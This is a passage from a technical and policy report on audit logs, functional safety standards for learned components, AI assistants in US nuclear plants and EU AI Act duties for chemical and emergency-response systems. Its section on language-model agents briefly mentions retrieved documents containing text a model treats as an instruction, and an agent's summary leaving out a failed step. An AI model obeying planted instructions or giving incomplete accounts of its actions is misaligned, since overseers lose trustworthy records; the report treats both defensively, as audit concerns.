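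The copy held elsewhere is essential because someone who controls the whole log can rebuild a chain that exists only there. Entries made since the last copy remain exposed, so copies should be frequent. The method detects changes but does not undo them, so recovering the original text requires a second copy of the log itself.

A hash chain does not show whether an entry was true when the system recorded it. A faulty detector's reading gets a valid hash, as does a false reason typed by an operator. The chain also does not reveal events that nobody logged. If console 2 had never recorded when the advice appeared, the chain would be intact and the operator would still get the blame. Numbering each device's messages exposes some gaps, and comparing the log with separate sources, such as camera footage or phone records, can expose others.

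### Replaying a decision

An investigator can test an explanation by rerunning the same inputs through the same software. A system with fixed rules should give exactly the same output. If it doesn't, the record is probably missing an input or a setting.

Learned components may give different outputs when run again on the same input. Parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences may change which of two nearly equal options scores higher. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. Storing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, helps but does not always reproduce the same result, so the log must keep the original output.

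When a system's output can vary between runs, the investigator can replay the case many times. If the model recommends evacuation in 96 of 100 runs, the original recommendation was typical. If it does so in only four, the station acted on an unusual output, and the investigator should ask why one run was enough to trigger the advice. If it never does so in 100 runs, the chance of that output under the replay conditions is probably below 3 per cent, by the 3/n rule used for auditing dismissed alarms, so the investigator should suspect that something is missing from the replay.

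Investigators can also remove one piece of evidence from the replay to see whether it affected the output, as testers do with the reasons a language model gives. For any replay, the station must keep the original inputs, such as the weather forecast a plume model used, not the corrected one issued later. It also needs access to the old model, which the supplier may have withdrawn, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it. Replays should run on a computer not connected to loudspeakers or public alerts, because Hawaii's false missile alert began as a drill on the live system.

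### Language-model agents

A language-model agent can search documents, query databases and operate other software before it gives advice, so an audit trail must record these steps as well as the final answer. Suppose an agent at the station advises people to stay in the concourse when the current plan requires them to leave. The log of its searches may show that it retrieved a superseded version of the plan and followed it correctly, which a reviewer who saw only the answer could mistake for bad reasoning. The fix would then be to remove the old plan from the library rather than retrain the model.

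The log should contain the agent's instructions, the model version and every tool call, meaning each request the agent sends to other software. For each call, it should record the exact input, the result, the time and the permission under which the call ran. It should also include failed and blocked calls, because an agent that could not reach the wind sensor, for example, may have relied on an old reading.

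An audit trail must include an exact copy of each document the system retrieves. A title or web address is not enough, because someone may edit the page later. The copy also lets investigators check whether the document contained text that the model treated as an instruction. If the same document is retrieved often, the system can store it once and put its hash in each log entry.

The software that carries out the tool calls should write these entries, and the agent should be unable to change them. The log should also keep the agent's summary and written reasoning, but investigators should check both against the tool calls, since a summary may leave out a failed step.

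### Flight recorders and the AI logging standard

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, which is meant to help companies meet the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. It reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), but was not yet complete in June.

ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the time, source, event type, data and severity level as items a log entry can include, and gives a user overriding the system as an example of an event. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, adds that logs must record details of errors and how the system handled them, including retries, fallbacks and whether it notified the user.

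Under the draft, a risk assessment largely determines which events are logged. The technical documentation must justify that choice and the precision of the timestamps, and specify how the system handles failures such as an overloaded log memory. Readings need only be as frequent as is technically feasible and sufficient to manage the risk. The draft also requires organisations to identify what protection the logs need against alteration, but it mentions tamper checks only as something logging can include, so a hash chain would meet the standard but a weaker safeguard might too.

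Flight recorder rules give companies much less choice about what to record. In 1987 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to fit certain aircraft with digital recorders that stored 6, 11 or 17 kinds of data, depending on when the aircraft was certified or built. Later rules raised the number to 88 for new airliners. A fixed list gives investigators comparable data from every aircraft and prevents an airline from leaving out an inconvenient measurement.

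Fixed lists have gaps too. FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, a later proposal to revise the rules, cites accident investigators who said that missing data had limited their investigations of several accidents and incidents, including the loss of TWA flight 800 in 1996. Recorders can also fail unnoticed. FAA's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders*, the 1987 rule, cites data on older recorders that scratched their traces on metal foil. In 37 of these recorders (48 per cent), at least one measurement had been malfunctioning before the accident or incident.

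The draft's flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to cover everything from chatbots to chemical detectors. ISO/IEC also argues, reasonably, that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. But this flexibility lets a provider decide what evidence will exist about its own failures. CBRNe systems resemble one another much more closely, so a regulator could set a minimum list of fields for them and let the provider add to it. The nuclear criteria are a good model because they give figures but allow a plant to justify a different solution.

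A regulator should also require tests of the log. After a drill, the station can give the log to someone who wasn't present, ask them to write down what happened, and compare their account with observers' notes. This would reveal missing fields as well as an unreadable printout like Salem's.

### Who may read the record

Investigators need the whole record, including detector positions, alarm settings and camera footage. Publishing all of it could help an attacker find weaknesses in the system, and would expose sick passengers and individual staff. According to VDE, the draft AI standard lets each organisation's rules determine who may read, write or delete logs. Outsiders may have access only with permission, and only if they can keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

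US law bars aviation accident investigators from releasing cockpit sound recordings, but they can publish a written transcript of the relevant parts. A public report on the station's alarm could similarly give the times, the decisions and the reason for the delay without naming the operator or revealing where the detectors are.

The organisation that runs the system should not decide alone what to withhold, since it may be protecting its reputation as much as public safety. It can also misjudge what the public needs, as Japanese officials did with the SPEEDI forecasts. An independent body with security clearance should see the full record and decide what to publish.

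Hashes can help readers trust a partly redacted log. The software hashes each field separately, together with a random number, then builds the entry's hash from these field hashes. The published version can replace a detector's position with its hash, and a reader can still check the other fields against the copy held by the fire service. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the position. The same method lets an organisation delete personal data later without breaking the chain.

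Staff also need to know how their employer will use the record. If managers treat every logged reason as material for a disciplinary case, operators will soon write only "followed procedure". One solution is to reserve the reasons for safety investigations, except in cases of deliberate misconduct.

After an incident, routine deletion has to stop. The 1987 FAA rules required certain operators to keep recordings for at least 60 days after an accident, and as part of its response to Salem, the NRC planned instructions for its regional offices on preserving evidence. At the station, an alarm that leads to an evacuation could automatically lock the relevant files and send a copy to the investigating authority, so that nobody has to remember to do it during the evacuation.

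## How learned components are tested and changed

An audit trail can show afterwards that an automatic shutdown failed, but people who live near a chemical plant need some assurance beforehand that it will work. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on sensors, controllers, valves and similar equipment working correctly. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop as an example of a safety function.

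The basic standard, IEC 61508, covers all industries, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. In the nuclear industry, IEC 61513 covers whole control systems, while IEC 60880 covers software for the functions most important to safety. The nuclear standards sort functions into categories and do not use the integrity levels described below.

### From tolerable risk to required reliability

Suppose engineers at a chlorine plant expect a serious leak once in ten years, and somebody is within reach of the gas in one leak out of five. Without protection, the gas would kill or badly injure someone about once in 50 years. The company and its regulator will tolerate this once in 10,000 years. An automatic shutdown must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 200, so it may fail in at most one leak out of 200 (a probability of 0.005).

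IEC 61508 groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). These are the bands for a function that is needed no more than once a year:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Failure-free tests needed to reach the band |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 3,000 |
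| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 30,000 |

The chlorine shutdown needs SIL 2. Its detectors, controller and valve all have to work, so their probabilities of failure roughly add up. The valve's share depends on how often staff test it, because a stuck valve stays stuck until somebody notices. On average, the fault has existed for half the time between tests, which gives:

probability of failure ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

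If the valve sticks 0.006 times a year on average and staff test it yearly, its probability of failure is 0.003. The table adds the other parts, with invented figures, and compares two changes. In the last column, the valve closes only if a learned component also identifies the gas as chlorine, which it does in 98 per cent of real leaks.

| Part | Valve tested yearly | Valve tested every two years | Learned check added |
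|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Controller | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Valve | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Learned check | none | none | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.0041 | 0.0071 | 0.0241 |
| Fails in one leak out of | about 240 | about 140 | about 41 |

Only the first design meets the target of one in 200. With less frequent testing, the shutdown stays within SIL 2 but misses the target, and the learned check reduces it to SIL 1. A classifier that recognises 98 per cent of leaks would cause most of the failures here, although that detection rate might look excellent in a research paper.

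### Why testing alone is not enough

The last column of the SIL table comes from the 3/n rule used for auditing dismissed alarms, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 200 takes about 600 tests without a failure. At one leak every ten years, it would take 6,000 years for the plant to have 600 real leaks, so engineers have to stage them.

Each staged leak must also add new information. Six hundred repeats of one release in one chamber would show that the system handles that release, but not a leak in winter or near a different detector. The standard's measure for functions that work continuously is dangerous failures per hour. Demonstrating even SIL 1 then takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which is 34 years for one installation or four months for a hundred identical ones.

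Realistic CBRNe tests are scarce because real agents have to stay in a test chamber, away from the air and dust of a working station. DHS ran 15 to 20 tests per agent in its trial of the Gen-3 biological detector, and a trial of that size would be too small even for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

Conventional equipment reaches higher safety integrity levels (SILs) because tests are only part of the evidence. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of many identical valves. Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or code, not wear, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for specifying, coding, reviewing and testing software rather than a failure rate calculation, and these methods become stricter as the SIL rises.

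### The assumptions that learned components break

These methods assume that engineers can write down in advance everything the software must do. Inspectors and testers can check software against a requirement such as "Close the valve if two of three detectors read above the limit." For a learned component, the training data largely take the place of the specification, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explains. A collection of 50,000 spectra does not state what the classifier should do when a detector is dusty. The ISO/IEC technical report, TR 5469, is also available in an identical Indian edition, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

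The standards also assume that an inspector can trace each piece of code to a requirement. Testers can then exercise every branch of the program and know which requirements they have covered. A neural network runs the same few operations on every input, and its behaviour depends on the values of its parameters, so running all its code once proves very little. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and readily notice when it misbehaves, which they can't do with a black box.

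In ordinary software, engineers usually add a separate safeguard for each hazard and verify it on its own. TR 5469 notes that extra training data for one hazard can change how a model responds to others. For example, training the classifier on a new cleaning fluid may stop the station's false alarms but also make the classifier worse at recognising a toxic chemical.

Finally, engineers need to know how a part can fail. A designer can plan for a valve that sticks open, sticks closed or leaks, but a classifier can give a confident wrong answer to an input only slightly different from one it handled correctly. The three regulators add that such a failure may spread through the rest of the system in unexpected ways.

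Some learned components avoid most of these problems. TR 5469 accepts that engineers can sometimes analyse and verify the parameters of a simple model after training, and then follow the existing standards. This could apply to a short points score that turns detector readings into advice, but almost certainly not to the neural network that identifies the chemical.

### What TR 5469 and TS 22440 propose

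When ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some prohibited it. The report describes methods but sets no requirements. It first sorts AI by its role, in six usage levels:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the chlorine plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A classifier that closes the valve |
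| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A program that warns of a failing detector |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Helps with development, with no automatic decision possible | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A program that adjusts production and so changes how often leaks occur |
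| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A program that plans staff holidays |

It then sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs extra methods to fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody knew of methods that would reduce the risk enough, so the scheme offers no route to using it except at level D. A component can contain several classes; for example, the ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

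For Class II, much of the work is choosing the test data. Engineers begin with the hazard analysis and check that the data cover every hazard in it. If one hazard is a toxic vapour on a dusty platform, for example, the data need enough examples of different dust levels, temperatures and detector ages. The component's output should also stay the same when an input changes in ways a human analyst would consider unimportant.

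Simulation can supply cases that are too dangerous or expensive to stage, and the tester always knows the right answer. TR 5469 recommends checking the simulator against physical tests, which also reveal effects that are hard to simulate, such as delays in the equipment. This check is important for CBRNe because if a simulator leaves out a common source of interference, even 10,000 simulated releases will not test the component against it.

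TR 5469 contains no table for converting AI test results into a safety integrity level (SIL), which the certification company Nemko lists among the report's limitations. The report does allow engineers to calculate a statistical limit on the error rate for a given mix of inputs. The three nuclear regulators wrote in 2024 that nobody yet had a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. These positions differ less than they seem to, because the statistical limit is valid only if the test inputs resemble the real ones, which nobody can show for a chemical attack that has never happened.

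ISO and IEC are turning the report, TR 5469, into a technical specification, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. BSI, the British standards body, describes the working group responsible as combining AI and functional safety experts. Part 1 will contain requirements and Part 2 will contain guidance; both became official projects in May 2024. Part 3 will give examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are final, a buyer who asks for "compliance with TR 5469" is asking for very little, because the report contains no requirements.

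### A simple system around a learned one

Since nobody can assign a reliable failure probability to the learned component, designers usually arrange the plant so that safety does not depend on it. Suppose a learned program adjusts the chlorine plant's pumps to save energy. The arrangement works in this order:

1. The learned program reads the sensors and proposes a pump speed of 95 per cent.
2. A limiter made of ordinary software calculates the highest safe speed under present conditions, 80 per cent, and passes on that figure.
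3. A monitor checks whether the sensor readings resemble the training data. If they do not, it hands the pumps to a plain back-up controller that wastes some energy but has known behaviour.
4. A separate shutdown system, with its own detectors, controller, valve and power supply, closes the valve if gas escapes. The learned program has no connection through which it could delay or cancel this.

Engineers sometimes call the limiter a safety cage. It is hard to set because equipment takes time to respond. If pressure is dangerous above 12 bar and can rise by 0.5 bar a second, and the pump takes eight seconds to slow down, the limiter has to act by 8 bar. But TR 5469 warns that very tight limits leave the learned program with nothing to do except follow them, which removes the reason for having it.

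The shutdown can now keep its SIL 2 rating whatever the learned program does, but the plant as a whole may still become less safe. If the program saves energy by running the equipment harder and leaks become three times as frequent, serious harm is expected about once in 4,000 years, even though the shutdown works as well as before. Level C exists because the safety calculation has to include how often the learned program makes the shutdown necessary.

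This arrangement depends on a simple measurement and a known safe state. A closed valve is usually a safe state for a chlorine pipe, but neither staying nor leaving is always safe for people in the path of a plume. A limiter could block some bad evacuation advice, such as directions to use a route the police have closed, but no simple rule can confirm that the rest is right.

Egawa and Mariani describe combining the outputs of several learned components where neither safe limits nor a back-up exists. Suppose two classifiers each miss 2 per cent of leaks and the system acts if either detects one. The system misses only 0.04 per cent of leaks if the classifiers' errors are unrelated, but about 1 per cent if half of each classifier's misses come from the same gap in shared training data. Using different teams, data and sensors makes shared errors less likely. Comparing two models trained on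 the same data is a poor test because both may make the same errors.

### The nuclear regulators' engineering advice

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend the simplest technology that can do the job, because engineers can analyse its failures more completely. They also want several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on the AI alone. They consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety.

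They expect existing nuclear standards to remain the starting point, since AI standards specific to the nuclear industry are unlikely to be ready soon. For an AI adviser in a control room, the operator would begin with the standards for control rooms, safety software and the classification of equipment. The operator would then use a gap analysis to list where the AI does not fit those standards, and choose a safeguard for each gap. This is more work than applying a single AI standard, but it lets an inspector see exactly which parts of the case are new.

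The regulators also favour dividing AI into modules with clear functions, so that engineers can trace a fault to one of them. A module that works in one place still needs new evidence that it works in another. For example, a program that detects fire on camera in an auxiliary building may be unsuitable for a room of safety equipment where conditions differ. A classifier approved for an outdoor chemical plant should not be used in an underground station based only on its old test results.

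Documents should explain the safety case in terms that users, developers and regulators all understand. They should cover how the AI can fail, how uncertain its performance is and which other equipment limits the damage. If the case relies on a limiter, for instance, the documents should show that the limiter works when the AI gives its worst possible output.

The NRC has continued this work since 2024. The September 2025 programme in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* includes a talk by its working group on gaps in the rules for AI and a session on a trial safety evaluation of machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment. This work prepares for future reviews but does not give plants a new standard.

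### AI assistants in US nuclear plants

Most AI in American nuclear plants has so far been used outside the safety systems. In 2026, nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to use AI in their operations, and most did, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that one supplier, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 US partners. Nuclearn's software helps plants search their records and prepare documents for the government.

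Another supplier, Atomic Canyon, launched its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) across the US nuclear fleet in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two tools, one that answers questions from regulations and technical reports and one that finds similar past events at other plants. The company trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data.

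Neither tool operates equipment. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told IEEE Spectrum that AI will not make operating decisions at nuclear plants in the short or long term. A search tool used this way has no SIL to meet, and a plant can reasonably adopt it with much less evidence than it would need for a shutdown system.

The boundary is less secure than it appears, because documents also affect safety equipment. Suppose an assistant at the chlorine plant retrieves an old procedure that calls for a valve test every two years, and an engineer follows it. The shutdown then misses its target, as the earlier table showed. The assistant therefore belongs at level C, although it appeared to be at level D because it has no connection to the valve.

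Suppliers are also moving from tools that find documents to tools that help judge what to do. Atomic Canyon planned to pilot a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026. Its related product, Neutron, connects to a plant's own procedures, maintenance history and licensing documents. At the NRC's 2025 workshop, a Nuclearn speaker gave a talk on AI and "50.59" documents, which are named after the federal rule under which a plant decides whether it may make a change without asking the NRC first. If an AI-drafted document wrongly states that approval is unnecessary and a tired engineer signs it, the NRC may not review the change at all.

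At Salem, the quality department did not review maintenance on the shutdown breakers because the work orders were misclassified. An assistant used across the whole fleet could repeat one such mistake at many plants, which the three regulators would call a common-cause failure.

AI is also moving into operator training and reactor control. *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (Halldale Group, 2026) reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are adding AI to operator training. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership with the US Department of Energy that is using AI to automate reactor control. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that Purdue University engineers adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first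 in the United States. The Purdue test was an experiment, and automatic control does not have to involve a learned component.

A plant can protect the boundary by approving each task separately instead of approving a product for all uses. "Search past events" and "draft a 50.59 decision" would need separate approvals even if the same assistant did both. The plant should also label every safety document that AI helped to write and have a specialist check a random sample against the original sources.

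### Controlling changes after approval

Test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. If a supplier retrains the classifier, the count of failure-free tests, strictly speaking, restarts at zero, because the new version may fail where the old one did not. Every unnecessary update therefore discards evidence that took a lot of work to collect.

For this reason, the scheme in TR 5469 allows AI at levels A to C to learn only during development, while AI at level D may continue learning in service. At a station with 240 false alarms for each real one, a classifier that kept learning from its own alarms would learn that dismissing them is almost always right. The approved version should stay frozen, including its settings and chemical library. This also applies to an assistant that runs on a supplier's computers, where the supplier could replace the model overnight unless the contract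 forbids it.

A frozen model can still become outdated. The regulators distinguish data drift, in which the inputs no longer resemble the original data, from model drift, in which the model no longer describes the real process correctly. A new cleaning product at the station would cause data drift. New ventilation could cause model drift in a program that traces a gas to its source, because the same sensor readings would now indicate a different source location.

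Staff can watch for data drift by counting how many readings the system marks as unfamiliar. If a normal week has about 10 such readings in 1,000 and one week has 40, something has probably changed. Staff should decide in advance what number triggers an investigation. This method does not show whether the classifier can still recognise a toxic chemical, because none may appear for years. Checking that requires regular test items, like the safe radioactive sources that auditors can send through a port.

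When an update is necessary, the retest has to cover every hazard, not only the problem that prompted the update. Suppose a new version raises accuracy from 96 to 97 per cent over 2,000 test samples but recognises only 93 of the 100 that contain a particular toxic chemical, whereas the old version recognised 99. The station should reject the update despite the higher overall accuracy. Running both versions side by side on live data adds evidence about harmless alarms but little about real releases.

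Falling back to manual operation takes preparation. The regulators advise planning how people will recognise that the AI needs intervention, how they will take control and when they may give it back. They also note the need to keep staff qualified for work that AI now assists. A station could practise by turning off the classifier during some shifts, while leaving the fixed-rule detectors running, and checking whether operators can still identify the cause of an alarm.

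Someone other than the developer should approve each new version, because developers tend to test for the problems they had in mind. IEC 61508 calls for more independence in safety assessment as the consequences of failure become more serious, from a separate person at the lowest level to a separate organisation at the highest. The approver needs the test results for each hazard, a list of everything that changed and the authority to reject the version. If an update fails at night, the shift supervisor should be able to restore the last approved version or switch to manual operation at once, without waiting for the approver.

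## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes some of these precautions legal duties, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. It entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed one of the Act's central definitions and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The first of these duties now apply from 2 December 2027, so as of December 2026 no CBRNe system has to meet them.

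Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A fire service that builds dispatch software for its own control room is both.

### How the Act classifies five systems

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, gives the Act's definition of an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The rest of the Act depends on this definition. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act therefore does not cover fixed-rule automation, such as a reactor protection system or a detector that closes the station's ducts at a set reading, but it does cover a neural network that identifies the chemical.

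An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6(1) or Article 6(2). Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, two of which matter most for CBRNe decision systems. Point 2 covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Point 5(d) covers evaluating emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients.

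The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission interprets these routes. They aren't binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

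#### Dispatch prioritiser

Suppose the control room receives 60 emergency calls in ten minutes after the release at the station, and software ranks them by urgency. That software is high-risk under point 5(d), even if a person makes the decision. In the European Commission's worked examples, software that only alerts a call-taker to a waiting call that sounds life-threatening is also high-risk. Software that only transcribes what a panicked caller says and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate the call.

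Article 6(3) exempts some tools that fall under Annex III but pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment for people to make. The Commission applies this exemption to a tool that interprets wildfire or flood data before a likely emergency to help commanders position their crews, but it treats a wildfire tool that gives a "clear recommendation of staff allocation" as high-risk. A small difference in output can therefore change a tool's classification. A map of the highest concentrations at the station would probably be exempt, but a message to send two decontamination crews to the north exit would not.

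#### Patient-triage tool

Software that decides which casualties an emergency department treats first is also high-risk under point 5(d). If it makes a clinical assessment or diagnosis, it is probably a medical device as well, in which case Article 6(1) and medical device law apply.

One of the Commission's examples closely resembles a CBRNe incident. A commander's display combines reports from responders, robots and drones with radioactivity or toxin readings, and shows casualties' locations and body temperatures. The Commission considers the display exempt because it presents facts without ranking the casualties. The exemption would be hard to defend if an update made the display mark the most heavily exposed people in red.

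#### Gas-network safety component

A learned component that recognises a leak in a gas network and closes a valve is high-risk under point 2, because its purpose is to protect people and property, which makes it a safety component. A conventional shutdown system on the same pipe serves the same purpose but is not an AI system, so the Act does not apply to it.

#### Plume forecaster

The Commission places general forecasting, such as modelling wildfire spread, outside point 5(d). Plume forecasting is very similar, but the software becomes high-risk if it also dispatches responders or recommends where commanders should send them. A forecasting model based on physics equations probably isn't an AI system, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system also exclude machine learning that only speeds up an established physics simulation.

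SAPEA likewise concludes that Annex III does not cover general disaster warning or risk prediction unless it directly affects dispatch. Software that advises officials to evacuate 20,000 people doesn't dispatch anyone, so it can be exempt from duties that apply to software ranking ambulance calls, even though a bad plume forecast could easily do more harm than a badly ranked call.

#### Military CBRN warning tool

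Article 2(3) excludes AI supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation supplies or uses it. A tool that warns only soldiers of a chemical attack is therefore outside the Act. If a civil protection agency borrows the tool during a flood at a chemical works, the Act applies to that use, because recital 24 covers even temporary civilian use. Even then, the tool would be high-risk only if it did something listed in Annex III or counted as a regulated product.

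SAPEA warns that AI tools may fall outside the Act when a state handles a CBRN incident or terrorism as a matter of national security. The concern is justified, but the exemption covers only tools used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Recital 24, the Act still applies to tools used for law enforcement or public security. A fire service's dispatch software therefore remains covered even if the police suspect terrorism and take over the response. It is less clear whether the Act covers a tool that an intelligence service runs and whose warnings reach civilian responders.

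| System | Provision | Classification | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch prioritiser | Annex III, point 5(d) | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Patient-triage tool | Annex III, point 5(d) | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Patient-triage tool that is only covered as a medical device | Article 6(1) and Annex I | High-risk if an outside body must assess it | 2 August 2028 |
| Learned leak shutdown in a gas network | Annex III, point 2 | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
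| Plume forecaster | None, unless it directs responders | Not high-risk | No high-risk duties |
| Military CBRN warning tool | Article 2(3) | Outside the Act while its use is exclusively military | None |

The classification depends more on the sector and the use than on the danger. Point 2 lists road traffic but not railways, and water supply but not chemical production. A learned component that shuts off a chlorine leak at a waterworks is probably high-risk under point 2, while the same component at a chlorine plant is not. The station's classifier would fall outside point 2 even if it closed the ducts by itself. It could still be high-risk through Annex I, or under point 5(d) if it called out the fire service automatically.

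### Logs and their retention

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain. The article does not expressly require logs to record who approved an evacuation or when advice appeared on the screen, or to be protected by something like a hash chain.

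The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act sets no equivalent minimum for systems that prioritise emergency dispatch, although their logs may be just as important after a death.

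Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is enough to investigate most known accidents. But the station has one false alarm a month, so six months of logs would contain six false alarms and almost certainly no real release. That is too little data to estimate the classifier's performance, so the period that "suits the system's purpose" should be several years for a rare hazard.

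When the duty is split, each party can meet its own part without having the full sequence of events. For example, the supplier's cloud may hold the classifier's scores while the station holds the record of the operator's actions. A contract should require both parties to use matching event numbers and to hand over their records after an incident.

### What the deployer must be told

Under Article 13, the instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known conditions that reduce it, and the measures for human oversight. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs. For the station's classifier, the instructions should list the chemicals in its library and give its results on a dusty platform.

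The article is mainly about transparency. The system must be clear enough for the deployer to interpret its output, but the provider must include information on how to explain an individual output only "where applicable". A provider could therefore supply a good manual and a screen that shows only a chemical's name and a score. It is debatable whether that is enough for an operator who has two minutes to act.

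EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024), by the European association for emergency numbers, adds that public bodies must assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they use it. Article 27 exempts the infrastructure components in point 2, so a fire service must assess its dispatch software but a gas company need not assess its leak shutdown system.

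### Reporting incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which the AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

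The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes a likely link to the AI system, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation. For example, a supplier would breach this rule if it retrained its classifier the night after a missed leak without informing the authority first. Reporting duties are lighter for some providers that already have equivalent ones under other EU law.

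Near misses are less certain to reach the regulator. If a high-risk AI system failed as Salem's automatic shutdown did, without hurting anyone, the failure would not meet the definition of a serious incident. Articles 20 and 26 require providers and deployers to inform the authorities when they find that a system presents a risk, and the deployer must then suspend its use. But someone must first recognise the failure as a sign of risk, and Salem's staff did not. A control room also needs a manual fallback, or suspending its dispatch software could cause more harm than the fault.

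### Does Article 14 require human approval?

SAPEA reads Article 14 as ruling out fully autonomous decisions in high-risk tasks. Its wording supports this reading only if "fully autonomous" means that nobody can supervise or stop the system.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. None of this requires a person to approve each action beforehand. The article matches the oversight measures to the system's "level of autonomy", which suggests that the law does not ban autonomous action altogether.

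Its fifth paragraph is stronger evidence against the broad reading. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The legislators wrote this approval rule for only one kind of system. The Act does not require anyone to approve an evacuation that software recommends.

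A human on the loop is therefore usually enough. Suppose a learned component closes a gas valve two seconds after detecting a leak. Nobody could approve that in time, but a supervisor can monitor the component, reopen the valve and turn the component off. This probably meets Article 14, which requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate". Turning the component off must leave the network safe, so the fixed-rule shutdown should keep working when the component is off.

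SAPEA also argues that people should set priorities and thresholds for action before a crisis, whether they rely on AI or expert judgement. It cites the trial after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake in Italy as a warning of the legal risk of not separating an uncertain forecast from the rule for acting on it. A valve that closes under a rule approved in advance fits this advice well, so SAPEA's general position is more compatible with automatic action than its reading of Article 14 is.

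Data protection law may set a stricter limit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. This right could apply when software refuses a named patient urgent treatment, but it is much less likely to apply when software operates a valve or orders the evacuation of a whole district.

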